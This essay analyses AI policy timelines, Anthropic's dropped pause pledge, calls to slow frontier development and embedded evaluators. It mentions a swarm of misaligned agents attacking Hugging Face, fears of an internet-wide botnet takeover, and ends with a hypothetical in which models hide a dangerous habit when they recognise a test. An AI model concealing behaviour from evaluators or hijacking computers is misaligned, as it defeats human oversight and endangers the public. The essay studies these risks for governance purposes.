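Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that AI models went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The timetable as of October 2026 somewhat supports the comparison. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports that the European Union postponed its duties for high-risk systems to two dates in 2027 and 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The last column of the table shows how many seven-week median leads fit between September 1, 2026, when Anthropic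 released Mythos 5.1, and each later date.

| Duty or power | Date | Median leads after September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers to enforce duties on general-purpose models | August 2026 | Already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 2.5 |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, first group | December 2, 2027 | 9 |
| Illinois audits | 2028 | 10 or more |
| EU duties for high-risk systems, second group | August 2, 2028 | 14 |

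Comparing the pace of lawmaking with that of model releases makes the law look slower than it is in practice. Legislators do not have to pass a new act for every model, because a duty to assess risks, once in force, also applies to later releases. But a law falls behind if it relies on a fixed test or a fixed amount of computing power, because developers may later build dangerous models that it does not cover.

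Anthropic tried to allow for this in its June proposal for federal rules. According to The Decoder, the company wants the government to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on what models can do. Developers above the threshold would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months after the rules take effect, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from choosing the most lenient one.

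Six months is nearly four times the median lead, so a risk report could be well out of date before the next one appeared. The 15-day deadline would be faster, but if it ran from the day a company discovered an incident, it would shorten only the oversight lag after discovery. It would not have shortened the weeks before OpenAI learned of the Medicare access.

Even prompt reports can be of little use if companies treat them as a formality. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, separate from its own safety policy. He worries that a company could satisfy the law with one document and make its real decisions by another, and he doubts that legislators can specify a risk report that is hard to game.

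### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Companies set many of their own rules, and competition can weaken these more directly than it weakens the law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic removed this commitment in the policy's third version, on February 24, 2026.

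Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Whether the argument works depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose three developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The combined chance is about 5.9 per cent. If one developer pauses, it falls to about 4 per cent, so the pause is clearly worthwhile for everyone else. But if the other two became more reckless and their risks rose to 3 per cent each, the combined chance would return to about 5.9 per cent. Anthropic's reasoning therefore requires its rivals to become more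 dangerous in its absence, or to set worse standards for the industry than it would have done, rather than merely to continue.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer saw any value in companies' safety pledges. The new version of the policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic plans for itself and those the whole industry would need. Readers can still compare the company's conduct with its plans, but Anthropic no longer commits to stop if it fails to meet them.

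This is good evidence that competition can weaken oversight, since the company gave competition as a reason. It is weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do in an emergency, because the company paused some of its higher-risk training six months after dropping the pledge. Without the pledge, though, outsiders can no longer predict when it will pause.

### Calls for a slowdown

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the industry to slow the rate at which models become more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would attempt. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

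Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models could not yet act coherently enough for researchers to learn how dangerous agents behave. He thinks an extra year or two would be useful now that researchers can study this behaviour directly. He proposed three steps: giving evaluators access like an employee's, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. He noted that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

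In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace development at the frontier. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can do this, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

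AI company employees had also called for restraint in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei links to in his first essay. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the companies' pledge in the accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

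| Step | What has followed | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Amodei took up the cause | No |
| Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators | METR staff started work by October 15 | No law requires it |
| Altman's promise of embedded evaluators | OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four groups on November 16 | No law requires it |
| White House accord | Anthropic and OpenAI cite it in describing their work with evaluators | No |
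| Limits on the pace of development | A proposal for legislation | No |

The promises have given some outsiders more access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal tools at Anthropic, and METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. METR's heavily redacted November reports came from an earlier arrangement, so they don't show how the new terms work in practice.

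OpenAI has gone less far. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes its agreements in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed a four-month pilot. The limits might prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

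Opponents of a slowdown disagree about what would happen without one. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example suggests that a company can hold back without waiting for its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's reasoning in February. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports his point. But each company delayed only one product, a much smaller sacrifice than slowing all research.

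Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei tries to answer this objection by combining a slowdown with restrictions on advanced chip exports to China. That makes his third step harder, because China has little reason to cooperate with a plan intended to keep it behind. Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

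Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He thought companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would give evaluators more time between releases, but it would not address models that companies already use internally, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face.

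### Why slow rules do not show selection

Slow testing and slow laws are relevant only to the last of the four questions set out earlier, whether a trait spreads faster than people correct it. They are not evidence that a trait is heritable, that its carriers spread because of it, or that it spreads against the developers' wishes, since a legislature could take ten years to regulate a product that never changed.

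Frequent releases can cause more failures even without selection. Suppose every new model has a 10 per cent chance of picking up a dangerous habit in training, and testers catch 60 per cent of these habits before release. Each released model then has a 4 per cent chance of having a dangerous habit. A company that releases two models a year has an 8 per cent chance of at least one such failure, while a company that releases eight has a 28 per cent chance. No model in this example inherits anything from another.

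Seven weeks is also a long generation for selection. At the 20 per cent advantage assumed earlier, a trait would take years to spread through model versions, which leaves time for several rounds of legislation. In notes that agents copy every day, the same trait could reach a majority within the four weeks METR had to test GPT-5. In that case, monitoring inside the company matters more than the dates of releases or laws.

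Anthropic's managers dropped its pledge knowingly, and the company neither failed nor gave way to a rival, so the decision does not show selection among companies, with cautious firms losing to reckless ones. Anthropic had kept the pledge through every earlier version of the policy and still became one of the two companies that, in Alberto's judgement, dominate the frontier. The pledge may have been only a small disadvantage up to then. To find selection at this level, researchers would have to show that companies with stricter policies fall behind because of them, and a handful of companies is too few to rule out chance.

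Hurried testing could still contribute to selection. Suppose ten candidate models share a dangerous habit, and five of them hide it when they recognise a test. If a brief test eliminates all five that show the habit openly but only one that hides it, the four remaining models all hide it. If the developer builds its next models from those four, and the new models keep the tendency to hide the habit, selection will have favoured concealment even though people made every choice. An embedded evaluator could look for this by retesting both rejected and accepted candidates under conditions that resemble ordinary use.
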